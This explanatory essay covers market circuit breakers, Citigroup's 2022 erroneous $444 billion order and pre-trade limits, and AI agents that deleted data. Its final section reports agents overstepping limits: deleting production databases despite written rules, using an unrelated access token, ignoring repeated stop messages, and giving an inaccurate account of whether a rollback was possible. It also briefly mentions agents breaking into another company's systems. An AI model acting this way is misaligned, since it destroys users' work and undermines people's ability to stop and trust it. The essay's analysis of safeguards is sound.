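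*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses records of individual trades and a difference-in-differences method, which compares how much two groups change over the same period to separate an event's effect from other influences. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after the market reopened. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The study concludes that the halts helped to stabilize the market. The extra buying is better evidence for this than the later calm, because the main purpose of a halt is to bring buyers back.

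Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts. *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* quotes him as saying that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold. On this view, the halts were close to false stops, though short ones.

### Why traders may sell before a halt

The magnet effect is a hypothesized tendency for trading to speed up as the price nears a halt threshold, because traders fear being locked in. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modeled the idea in 1994, and Jian and colleagues summarize his model. It has two trading periods and traders who have to trade for reasons such as a need for cash. Without a circuit breaker, they split their orders between the periods, because one large order moves the price against them more than two small ones. With one, they trade everything in the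 first period when the price is near the threshold, in case a halt prevents them from trading in the second.

Suppose an investor needs to sell 1,000 shares today. Selling them all at once lowers the price enough to cost her $100, while each sale of 500 costs $25. If she sells half now and a halt prevents the second sale, she loses another $525, perhaps because she misses a loan payment. If the probability of a halt is p, splitting the order costs her an average of 25 + 25(1 − p) + 525p dollars. When p is above 10%, this exceeds $100 and she does better to sell everything now. If many investors make the same calculation, their sales push the price towards the threshold for a halt, which raises p for everyone else.

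The result depends heavily on how long the halt lasts. If the market will reopen in 15 minutes, so that a missed sale costs the investor only $75, splitting the order never costs more, whatever the value of p. This may be why China's second threshold caused a rush and the American one at 13% apparently did not. The five-second pause in the E-mini in 2010 was too short to give anyone much reason to sell early.

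Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, reach a similar result without traders who are forced to sell. In their model, a single stock pays one dividend at the end of the day, and the expected dividend D changes with the news:

dD = μD dt + σD dZ

Here μ is its average growth rate, σ is its volatility and dZ is a random shock. One type of investor correctly believes the growth rate is μ, while the other believes it is μ + δ, where δ rises after good news and falls after bad. If the stock price falls by a fraction α from its opening level, trading stops for the rest of the day.

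While the market is open, the more optimistic investors borrow money to buy extra shares, knowing that they can sell if bad news comes. They cannot sell once trading stops, and a large enough fall in prices would then leave them unable to repay. They therefore have to sell enough shares to repay all their loans before the halt. Somebody has to own those shares, so the price must drop until the pessimists are willing to buy them.

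A small group of pessimists can therefore have a large effect. For example, if optimists value a share at $100 and pessimists value it at $90, the normal price is about $99 when pessimists hold 10% of the wealth, and it drops by $9 to $90 at the halt. When pessimists hold half the wealth, the price starts at about $95 and drops by only $5.

Investors can foresee this drop, so they start selling before the market reaches the threshold. The model predicts lower prices, higher volatility and a greater chance of reaching the threshold than in a market without a halt. It also predicts some benefit, because the halt makes very large daily price ranges less likely.

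Both models depend on traders who can anticipate the threshold and have something to lose from it. Knight's router could not anticipate a limit and had nothing to lose from one, so it would not have traded faster as it approached a limit on its position.

### Evidence for and against a magnet effect

Jian and colleagues tested the idea on minute-by-minute prices of Chinese index futures. As the CSI 300 approached the 5% threshold, the chance that futures prices would fall in the next minute stayed at about 50%. Ordinary volatility did not rise significantly, but sudden price jumps became more common. For each percentage point that the index moved towards the threshold, the chance of a jump in a given minute rose by about 1.2 percentage points, when the average chance was 1.6%. They found no such link in a period without circuit breakers, when the index also made a large move.

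This is some support for a magnet effect, but it rests on only ten jumps in the main futures contract, and the statistical model had 15 explanatory variables. The result held for only one of the two other contracts they tested. They also found that traders' demand for immediate trades rose before a halt while the supply of waiting orders did not change significantly, which fits Subrahmanyam's account of people bringing their trades forward.

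The fear of a halt seems to have affected buyers as well. Individual Chinese shares have daily price limits, and *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group that rose to their upper limits while the market was collapsing. By one measure, the pull of the upper limit was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of the market-wide threshold.

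*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the earlier paper, compares its model with US E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely, as the model predicts. Volatility also rose faster near the threshold. But bad news both brings the market closer to a threshold and makes it more volatile, so the pattern alone does not prove that the threshold caused the volatility. There were also few observations near a threshold. Between 2013 and early 2021, the S&P 500 fell by 6% or more during the day only five times, all between 9 and 18 March 2020.

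The exchanges drew the opposite conclusion from some of the same days. In 2016 an SEC advisory subcommittee, citing China, had suggested raising the first threshold from 7% to 10%. The MWCB Working Group rejected the change because the index fell well past 7% on most of the halt days and turned back before 13%, which it took as evidence that neither threshold had attracted prices.

That reasoning has a gap, because a magnet effect would speed up the fall before the halt, and where prices settle afterwards is weak evidence of it. On 16 March the market fell past 7% in one second, which left no time for a rush during normal trading hours. The index's low that day, down 12.2%, is better evidence, since it came within a percentage point of the second threshold without reaching it. But traders stood to lose only 15 minutes of trading at that threshold. The group drew no conclusion about the 20%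 threshold, where they would lose the rest of the day.

Together, the studies make a magnet effect plausible when the halt is long and the threshold is close, as in China, but leave it unproven for short halts. China's rule was also new and most of its traders were individuals, while American firms had traded under theirs for decades and could practise in regular tests.

### Choosing the threshold

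Chen recommends setting thresholds in proportion to a market's normal volatility, since a tight threshold in a volatile market will interrupt ordinary trading. Regulators can easily misjudge that volatility if they rely on prices from before the rule. In the last two weeks of December 2015, the typical one-minute change in CSI 300 futures was 0.077%. With that figure, the formula above gives a 6% chance of an early close after the first halt on 7 January, compared with 42% using the volatility of the week after those two. Chen and colleagues warn that the magnet effect can cause such an error, because the rule changes the behaviour the estimate depends on.

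Another option is to base halts on something other than price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes a volatility threshold, which reduces the magnet effect in its model. Chen would have regulators look for direct signs that a market is not working. Such signs would help separate a panic from a fall that the news justifies, but a rule based on them would be harder to write and automate than one based on an index.

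South Korea's market-wide halt triggered often in 2026, a volatile year. The exchange halts trading for 20 minutes when its main index, the KOSPI, has stayed more than 8% down for over a minute, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). A ten-minute auction follows. A second halt applies at 15%, and the market closes for the day at 20%. The one-minute condition slows detection but avoids halting the whole market over a momentary dip.

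The halt on 26 June was the fifth of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), and the newspaper reported another on 13 July. More followed on 28 and 29 July. Press counts differ, but there were at least eight halts in seven months, whereas the American rule had halted trading on only five days between 1988 and 2020. The reported causes ranged from profit-taking in technology shares to fighting between the United States and Iran. A 20-minute halt could not resolve any of these, and on 29 July, one day after the previous halt, the index fell another 8%.

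South Korea also has a milder stop, called a sidecar, which suspends only program trading (orders placed by computer programs). On 28 July the exchange used the sidecar first, but the index still fell 8%. On 15 October the KOSPI opened 5.59% lower, and the exchange suspended program trading for five minutes at 9:08 a.m. Three minutes later the index was down 5.05%, The Korea Times' *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported. That is too short a time to credit the sidecar with the improvement. But a false stop of this kind does much less harm than closing the market, because people can still buy and sell.

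## Citigroup, 2022: limits applied before an order is sent

A market-wide halt takes effect only after prices have fallen. A firm can act earlier by checking each order before sending it and blocking any that breaks a preset limit. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. Preset limits blocked more than half of that amount. The trader clicked past the warnings about the rest, and a selling program sold about $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed and cancelled the order.

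Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined the bank in May 2024. The FCA oversees markets, and the PRA, part of the Bank of England, supervises large banks and investment firms.

### A number in the wrong box

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, which would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices. The trader planned to hedge part of that exposure by selling European shares. A tool that calculated how much of each share to sell was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader typed the order directly into the desk's order-entry system.

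The system had one box for the order's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units, each worth more than $7,600, and the system created 349 orders for shares in 13 countries.

One field on the screen normally multiplied the number of units by the index price, which would have exposed the mistake. That morning the price feed was down, so the system used −1 in place of the missing price. The trader saw −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the order's actual total, but the trader did not check them.

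### Why the warnings failed

The system applied two kinds of limit. A hard block refuses an order, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block only produces a warning, which the trader can dismiss.

| Limit | Level | Type | Result on 2 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one order | $2 billion | Hard | With the next limit, stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Number of shares in one order | 200 million | Hard | See above |
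| Value of one order | $50 million | Soft | Trader overrode it |
| One order as a share of the stock's average daily volume | 30% | Soft | Trader overrode it |
| Value of the whole basket | $100 million | Soft | System could not calculate the value, and trader overrode it |

At 08:56 a single window listed 711 warnings, 65 from hard blocks and the rest from soft ones, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The window showed only 18 lines at a time, so reading every warning would have meant scrolling through 40 screens, which the system did not require. The trader could click one button to cancel everything or another to override all the soft warnings at once, and clicked the override.

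The warning about the whole basket was at the bottom of the list. It gave no dollar figure, because the system lacked the market data to calculate one.

Traders on the desk had also learned to expect this window. In November 2020 one of them clicked through it and sent orders with price limits that should not have been on them. The trader explained that the window often appeared because of problems with market data. A warning that often appears on harmless orders carries little information, and people soon stop reading it. Citigroup's auditors had found in August 2020 that nobody was checking whether traders had good reasons for overriding soft blocks.

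Better design would have helped, but perhaps not enough. The trader clicked "OK" on a second window that displayed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and asked for confirmation.

The hard blocks worked because they did not depend on anyone paying attention. Their weakness was that they checked each stock separately. If the $444 billion had been spread evenly over the 349 stocks, each order would have been worth $1.27 billion, and the $2 billion limit would have stopped none of them.

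The FCA concluded that a hard block on the value of the whole basket would have cancelled every order. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since May 2013, and its limit was $4 billion by 2022, but the bank had not introduced one in London. A hard block on each order's share of daily trading volume would also have stopped the entire basket. The London system had one, set at 95%, but applied it only to orders that bypassed the bank's selling programs.

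A basket limit also needs a rule for missing data, or a broken price feed can disable it just as it disabled the warning. The safest rule is to refuse any order whose value the system cannot calculate. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, which sets out what the regulator has found at American brokers, recommends keeping a substitute price ready, such as the previous day's close.

### Fourteen minutes of selling

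Citigroup's trading system rejected seven of the remaining 291 orders because data was missing or markets were closed for a holiday. It passed the other 284, worth $189 billion, to a program that spreads sales over the day in line with each stock's usual trading volume.

| London time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:54 | Trader enters the basket |
| 08:56 | Hard blocks stop $248 billion, and the trader overrides the other warnings |
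| 08:56:40 | Selling program starts work on the orders |
| By 08:56:46 | Monitoring screen shows 284 alerts, one for each order |
| 09:07 | Trader notices an unexpected position |
| 09:10:30 | Trader cancels the basket after several attempts |
| 09:31 | A risk team e-mails the desk covering for the monitoring team |

The stop latency was 13 minutes and 50 seconds. Software flagged the orders within six seconds, so detection was almost immediate if those alerts count. But nobody acted on the alerts, and nobody who could stop the orders knew about the mistake for more than ten minutes.

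The team that normally watched these alerts was on leave and had handed over at 08:48 to a desk that usually monitored clients' orders. When share prices fell, that desk called other traders at the bank and searched the news for a cause, although its monitoring system linked all 284 alerts to one trader. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent its e-mail 20 minutes after the cancellation, received no reply and followed up four hours later.

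The trader found the mistake by chance, while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The risk system showed a short position of $800 million and growing, but the trader expected a long position of about $1.1 billion. Stopping the order then took three and a half minutes, compared with about 40 minutes at Knight. The trader could see which order was wrong and cancel it, whereas Knight's staff had to search for a fault in their software.

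Automatic stops inside the trading system prevented much of the damage. They suspended 242 of the 284 orders, worth $163 billion, after selling had begun, mostly because the orders were generating messages too quickly. Another control, which suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved 15%, caught only eight orders. Citigroup had raised that trigger from 5% in March 2020 because the pandemic had made prices more volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since.

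The selling program's schedule helped too. In almost 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. If the trader had chosen to sell everything immediately, they would have had far less time to cancel the order.

Citigroup lost $48 million, or 3.4% of the value of the shares it sold. It lost about $3.5 million a minute, roughly a third of Knight's average. If the monitoring desk had cancelled the orders one minute after the alerts, the bank would have sold about $110 million of shares and lost about $4 million, assuming a constant rate of sales.

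Other investors may also have lost money. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close, and several national indices dropped for a few minutes. The regulators said only that the falls coincided with the sales, but the timing makes a connection likely. The $48 million does not include the losses of investors who sold at the lower prices during those minutes.

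The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, each after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine also covered failings since 2018, which it had repeatedly warned the bank about. By 13 May 2022 Citigroup had added a $4 billion hard block on baskets and extended the 95% volume limit to orders like these. It had also cut the limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price trigger to 5%.

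### What American and European rules require

The main American rule on such limits is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which Knight broke in 2012. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains why the regulator wanted automatic checks before each order is sent. If a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and its owner takes two minutes to notice, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A limit of $1 million would stop it after 166 orders, or about a sixth of a second.

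The rule requires brokers to reject any order that looks like a mistake because of its price or size, or because it duplicates another. They must also reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset limit on total credit or capital. This kind of limit would have stopped Knight's router.

Brokers must count orders against the limit as they send them. Some firms objected that this exaggerates their risk, because certain strategies place many orders and complete few. The SEC therefore lets brokers discount unfilled orders if a reasonable model supports it. If a broker expects 10% of its orders to trade, a $1 million limit allows $10 million of orders. But the model may fail in a crash. If half of those orders trade, the broker ends up with a $5 million position, five times its limit.

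The rule also banned "naked" access, in which customers sent orders to an exchange under a broker's name without any checks by the broker. Naked access saved time and money, and several firms warned that small traders would struggle to compete without it.

The SEC estimated that the rule would cost 1,375 brokers a total of $114 million to set up and $113 million a year to maintain. Knight's loss was about four times the setup estimate. Some firms gave far higher estimates, from $500,000 to more than $2 million a year per broker. At $1 million each, the total would be about $1.4 billion a year, or three times Knight's loss. The SEC replied that most brokers already had most of the controls, which makes its estimate more plausible as an average.

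MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets, requires similar checks. Firms that trade by algorithm must limit the price, value and volume of their orders, the number of messages they send and how often a strategy can repeat itself. They must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. British regulators apply much the same requirements.

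In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, published guidance on these rules in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. Firms must have hard blocks, while soft blocks are optional but strongly recommended. Traders should not be able to override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, or get around it by splitting an order into smaller pieces. ESMA recommends that traders have to take an active step, such as entering the order again, to dismiss a soft warning. At Citigroup, this would have given the trader another chance to notice the entry in the wrong box.

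ESMA also expects firms to add up the small orders a program sends and compare the total with the original order, to catch programs stuck in a loop. Knight's router lacked this check in 2012. The guidance is not binding, but the underlying law is.

### What limits miss and what they cost

A basket limit would have prevented Citigroup's entire loss, while the monitoring teams and their 284 alerts prevented none of it. This seems to show that limits are better than stops, but a limit only works against harm that someone anticipated, and it has to be loose enough to allow normal business.

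Citigroup's new $4 billion basket limit is 69 times the size of the sale the trader intended, so a mistaken basket of $3.9 billion would pass it. If a program sold that whole basket at the same 3.4% loss, the bank would lose about $133 million, nearly three times its actual loss. The tighter limits on individual orders might block part of the basket, but someone would still need to stop the rest. A basket limit of $100 million would catch far more errors, but it would also block large sales that clients wanted.

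Dividing a limit among several markets also has a drawback. The SEC gives the example of a customer with a $1 million limit who trades on five exchanges. The broker can set a limit of $200,000 on each, but it cannot move unused credit from one to another. To place a $300,000 order on one exchange, the customer must split it or wait, even if the other four limits are untouched. A single central count avoids this, but every order must pass through it.

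Limits can cause losses too. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to transfer about 3.5 million shares of one company by buying and selling the same number at the closing price. An exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million per order. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part again, for 2 million shares, just before the closing auction ended. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The limit worked as designed, but neither the exchange nor the bank's systems linked the two orders.

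Firms can also weaken their own limits over time. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's traders made about 985 changes to the maximum size of the price quotes that one system could send to clients, without the approval that the bank's rules required. The traders did not know they needed approval, and nobody was checking the changes. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, so most probably did little harm.

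A more serious failure came in May 2021. Citigroup had switched off one check in its order router because another system performed it. A software bug had then disabled three others, including the one against duplicate orders. When a client's order triggered a fault, the router sent about 600 orders a second to an exchange. The exchange noticed at 14:27, and Citigroup stopped the orders by 14:45, when the router had sent 1,066,493. At that rate, the fault began at around 14:15. Citigroup's monitoring team received no alert because the alerts came from a disabled check.

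The limit and the alarm had therefore failed together. A manual stop worked after about half an hour because the exchange was monitoring trading independently. A firm that relies on limits still needs a monitor that does not depend on them and a quick way to stop the system.

### Kill switches and the danger of cutting off a firm

A rule requiring a kill function does not guarantee a fast stop. Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel a single basket. The bank's own auditors had warned in 2018 that weaknesses in its electronic trading could leave it unable to monitor properly when its kill switches were activated and when trading resumed. ESMA adds that a firm using another company's trading program must be able to suspend it without that company's consent.

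After Knight's losses, the SEC called for kill switches on trading platforms, and exchanges introduced them. An exchange's switch can cancel a firm's waiting orders and refuse new ones even if the firm's own systems have failed or its managers haven't decided what to do. But an exchange can monitor only the trades on its own market. Citigroup's sales averaged about $108 million in each of 13 countries, so an exchange that cut firms off at $200 million might not have stopped them. ESMA tells firms not to rely solely on exchanges' limits.

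Some industry experts thought such switches could backfire, according to *Kill switches may lead to systemic risk, expert warns*. Suppose a firm has bought $100 million of futures from clients and has sold only $40 million of shares to offset them when an exchange cuts it off, leaving it with $60 million of exposure. A 5% fall in prices then costs it $3 million. If the firm is a large market maker, other traders also lose the orders they were relying on, as they did in the Flash Crash. A big enough loss could leave the firm unable to pay the people it trades with.

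But leaving a faulty program connected can spread losses too. The SEC argued in 2010 that a price shock caused by a computer error could move quickly through linked markets. Halting only part of a firm's trading also reduces the danger. ESMA describes responses ranging from blocking one order, to suspending an algorithm for a single client or market, to withdrawing from the market altogether. Citigroup's trader cancelled one basket, and the rest of the bank could go on trading.

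A narrow stop works only if someone knows which program is at fault. If nobody does, as at Knight, a wide stop is usually better, provided the firm can still place orders that reduce its positions.

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

Most trading firms now have limits of this kind, and supervisors' recent criticisms are mainly about how firms set and maintain them. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money, all of which had adequate pre-trade controls. Many applied them on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm.

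At some firms, however, it was unclear who was responsible for the controls, and compliance staff had a poor understanding of how they worked. Some firms tested their programs against too few market conditions. The FCA asked two of the firms for formal confirmation of improvements, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The review relied largely on firms' own assessments, along with data and meetings, so it is better evidence that the controls exist than that they would stop an unfamiliar fault.

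FINRA's latest findings on American brokers include several problems that had already contributed to losses at Knight or Citigroup. Some brokers set limits at levels that made no sense for their business. Others changed limits during the day without approval, or had no procedure to ensure that temporary increases ended. Some exempted certain types of order from their price checks, as Knight had done with orders for the opening auction. FINRA also criticised brokers for relying on separate systems without considering a customer's activity across all of them. It does not report how common each problem is.

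A sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022 prompted ESMA and national regulators in the EU to review pre-trade controls in 2024. They found that most firms had such controls, but their quality varied and was "not always robust". ESMA now expects firms to count how often each limit triggers and to use those figures when reviewing that limit. It also expects them to test limits before use and again after any incident that suggests a limit may have failed.

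The 2026 guidance also covers firms that use AI models, including generative ones, to produce trading signals. A conventional program then turns the signals into orders, often without a person checking them. ESMA wants firms to set limits that account for the full range of signals the program might receive. A cap on order size can work even if nobody understands why a model produced a particular signal. Testing is harder because firms may adjust or retrain a model many times, and ESMA warns that a series of small changes can add up to a large one that nobody has tested.

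## AI agents that deleted data before anyone could stop them

AI agents use software tools that can let them edit files, send e-mail or delete a company's database. In three widely reported cases since July 2025, an agent deleted data that its user wanted to keep. Each user had set written rules against such actions, but the rules were only text for the model to follow and, like Knight's $2 million position limit, could not block anything.

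### PocketOS: one request, nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On the afternoon of 24 April 2026, it lost its live database and, apparently, its recent backups. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, founder Jer Crane says that a coding agent (Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in the firm's staging environment, a copy of its system for testing. The agent found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

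To do this, the agent used an access token (a password for programs) that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but the token gave full access to the Railway account. The agent sent a single request to delete the volume, which turned out to hold the live database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

Within ten minutes, Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, in a public post. By then, stopping the agent could not have helped, because it had done all the harm in its first action. Even if Crane had shut Cursor down a second after it sent the request, Railway's servers would still have carried out the deletion.

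Recovery took much longer. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

Railway restored the data on Sunday, so a usable copy had existed for most of those two days without the people who needed it knowing. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Cooper both say the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete.

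Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that customers could limit a token to one workspace or project, though the page for creating tokens did not make this option obvious. Both are partly right, because a project token limits where a program can act, but Abdelwahab does not describe any token that permits only one kind of operation, such as managing domains. Even a project token created to manage the live site's domains might therefore have been able to delete the live database.

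They also disagree about the backups. Crane believed they had been stored in the deleted volume and were lost with it. Abdelwahab writes that the request only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Crane's three-month-old copy was therefore the newest he could reach himself, but newer ones existed.

Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" and an old part of Railway's programming interface, which lacked the 48-hour delay that applied to deletions in its dashboard. Railway's staff already knew about that gap. Eleven days earlier, a customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same command, as antjanlaban (2026) describes in *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's help forum. An employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated, but did not mention disaster backups, so it is unclear whether Railway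 could have restored that customer's data too.

### Replit: an empty database and a wrong answer

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with an agent from the programming platform Replit. The agent then deleted a database with 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr. It could reach the live data because the app used one database for both testing and real records, which Lemkin's team had not realised. Lemkin had told the agent to stop changing the code, with eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce such an instruction.

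Lemkin discovered the deletion only when he came back to the project, according to a Fast Company report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. By then it was too late to stop it, and it is not clear how long the database had been empty.

80 Level quotes the agent's explanation that it had run a single "push" command, which changes a database to match the structure described in an app's code. Prisma, which makes database tools, says such commands are meant for development and delete any data that no longer fits. In another message, reported by PC Gamer, the agent wrote that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds".

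These messages are weak evidence because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened. The agent wrote that it ran the command after finding the database apparently empty, but it didn't explain why the database would have appeared empty. If that account is right, something else may have emptied the database first, or an earlier query may have failed. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised to investigate what happened, NDTV reported.

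The agent was wrong about recovery. It told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually. Fast Company instead credits Replit with the recovery. Replit could already rewind its databases to any moment in a period of typically up to seven days. Neon, which supplied the databases, had explained this on 12 July, several days before the deletion.

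Believing the agent could therefore have done Lemkin more harm than the command did. If he had accepted its answer and started again, the old data would probably have expired about a week later, making a reversible loss permanent.

### OpenClaw: three minutes of stop messages

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, watched an AI agent delete messages from her inbox. She was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini at home and controlling it by chat from her phone. It could run commands on the computer and move messages in her e-mail accounts. She asked it to suggest which messages in one inbox to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting them anyway.

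Yue attributes the failure to the size of the inbox. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session exceeds that limit, the agent's software replaces older text with a summary, a step known as compaction. Yue believes the summary left out her instruction. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which never grew large enough to trigger compaction. But she was not certain of the cause. She told other users that she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find and might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

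According to a screenshot described by Willison (2026), Yue asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. Yue then ran to the Mac mini and ended the agent's processes.

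She decided what to do in about a minute. Carrying out the decision took at least two more minutes, plus the time to run to the computer. At Knight, by contrast, staff probably spent most of the time deciding what to do.

OpenClaw had a kill switch in the chat. A message consisting only of the word "stop" would have ended the task, as other users pointed out to Yue, but PC Gamer noted that she never sent one. The software passed her longer messages to the model as ordinary text.

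OpenClaw (2026) changed this in a test version released shortly after her post. "Stop openclaw" and "do not do that" now work as stop commands, with or without exclamation marks, as do equivalents in several other languages. The phrase still has to be the whole message. This prevents false stops when someone writes "stop sending me the weekly summary", but "Stop don't do anything" might still fail. A large red stop button in the app would avoid the problem because users wouldn't need to know which phrases work.

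Windows Central reported that Yue lost track of hundreds of e-mails. They were probably recoverable, because the commands in the screenshot moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them. PC Gamer raised the possibility that the story was invented. That seems unlikely, since Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and it embarrassed her in her own field, but the public evidence comes from her.

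### What a faster stop could have saved

Yue's e-mails disappeared in batches, so stopping the agent sooner would have saved some of them. Suppose the agent trashed 300 messages at a steady rate between 5:59 and 6:04. If "Do not do that" had worked at 6:01, it would have saved 180 of them. A stop message that worked immediately would have saved nothing at PocketOS. The same is probably true of the Replit deletion, if the agent was right that it ran a single command.

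One command can set off a long series of deletions, so counting commands does not always separate the two kinds of harm. In September 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted about 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. The developer had told it to change only a test copy. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) attributes the mistake to a Windows directory junction, a link that makes a folder stored in one place appear in another. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* also treats the account as an allegation.

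If the figures are right, the agent deleted about 466 files a second. Someone who interrupted it after 20 seconds would have lost around 9,300 files and kept 38,700. But few people watch an agent closely enough to react that quickly, and many use agents so that they do not have to watch. An automatic stop after 100 deletions would have triggered in about a fifth of a second. The stop would also have to end the deletion command itself, which can keep running after the agent shuts down.

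### Fixes before and after the action

Most of the changes that followed these incidents either block a harmful action in advance or make it reversible. Only OpenClaw's new stop phrases make the stop itself faster.

| Measure | Who adopted or proposed it | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Separate databases for testing and live data | Replit | Before the action |
| Planning-only mode, in which the agent cannot change anything | Replit | Before the action |
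| Tokens with narrower permissions | Railway, which is redesigning how customers choose them | Before the action |
| Confirmation outside the agent | Crane proposed it for all destructive operations | Before the action |
| 48-hour delay before deletion, including backups | Railway | Makes the action reversible |
| Easier restoration of earlier versions | Replit | Makes the action reversible |
| More stop phrases | OpenClaw | During a series of actions |

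Separating the databases would have protected Lemkin's records from anything the agent did in testing. Separation does not protect against changes that someone later applies to the live database. Developers usually make these changes through migrations, which are files of commands that run in order, and Prisma warns that migrations have few safeguards. An agent could write a migration that deletes a column of customer addresses, and a person could apply it without reading it.

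Crane wants destructive requests to require an approval that the agent cannot give itself, such as a reply to a text message. This would have stopped the PocketOS deletion if Crane had read the message and refused. But people who receive many approval requests tend to approve them automatically, as Citigroup's trader did with 711 warnings. Confirmation is therefore most useful for rare actions, which should include deleting a live database.

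Railway chose to delay deletions made through its programming interface rather than require confirmation. Abdelwahab explains that customers' automated scripts rely on the interface to carry out valid requests at once. A confirmation step would block a script that runs at night with nobody present, while a delay lets the script finish and keeps the data for two more days. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) presents the change as protection against both runaway scripts and overeager agents.

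With this delay, Crane could have restored the volume himself ten minutes after the deletion. However, someone has to notice the loss within 48 hours. If an agent deletes a volume at 4 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, they are 17 hours too late. A prompt alert to the owner is therefore as important as the delay. The delay also applies only to whole volumes. If an agent empties the tables inside a database, as the one at Replit reportedly did, the volume remains and Railway has nothing to undelete. Recovery then depends on a backup or a history of the database's contents.

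Backups help only if the agent cannot delete them too. On 4 November 2026, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who had asked it to renumber some pages. Baude got the files back because Dropbox had kept earlier versions that the agent could not delete, according to Cross. PocketOS also recovered its data from copies that its token could not delete, but it had to wait for Railway to find them. A firm that keeps its own backup with a second provider, under a separate password, can restore its data without the first provider's help.

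Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through Railway's newer service, which offers them a fixed set of tools, and writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That claim is too strong because, although the service blocks commands outside the set, an agent can still misuse a tool it has permission to use, as OpenClaw did when it deleted Yue's e-mails.

Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had published an explanation of the PocketOS deletion when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery. Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour therefore comes from angry customers and from hosting companies defending their products. These cases also became public because they went badly, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents delete data by mistake. They are better evidence that deleted data can be recovered, since both the customer and the vendor confirmed that the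 data came back in the PocketOS and Replit cases. But restoring a backup does not undo the harm when an agent breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026.

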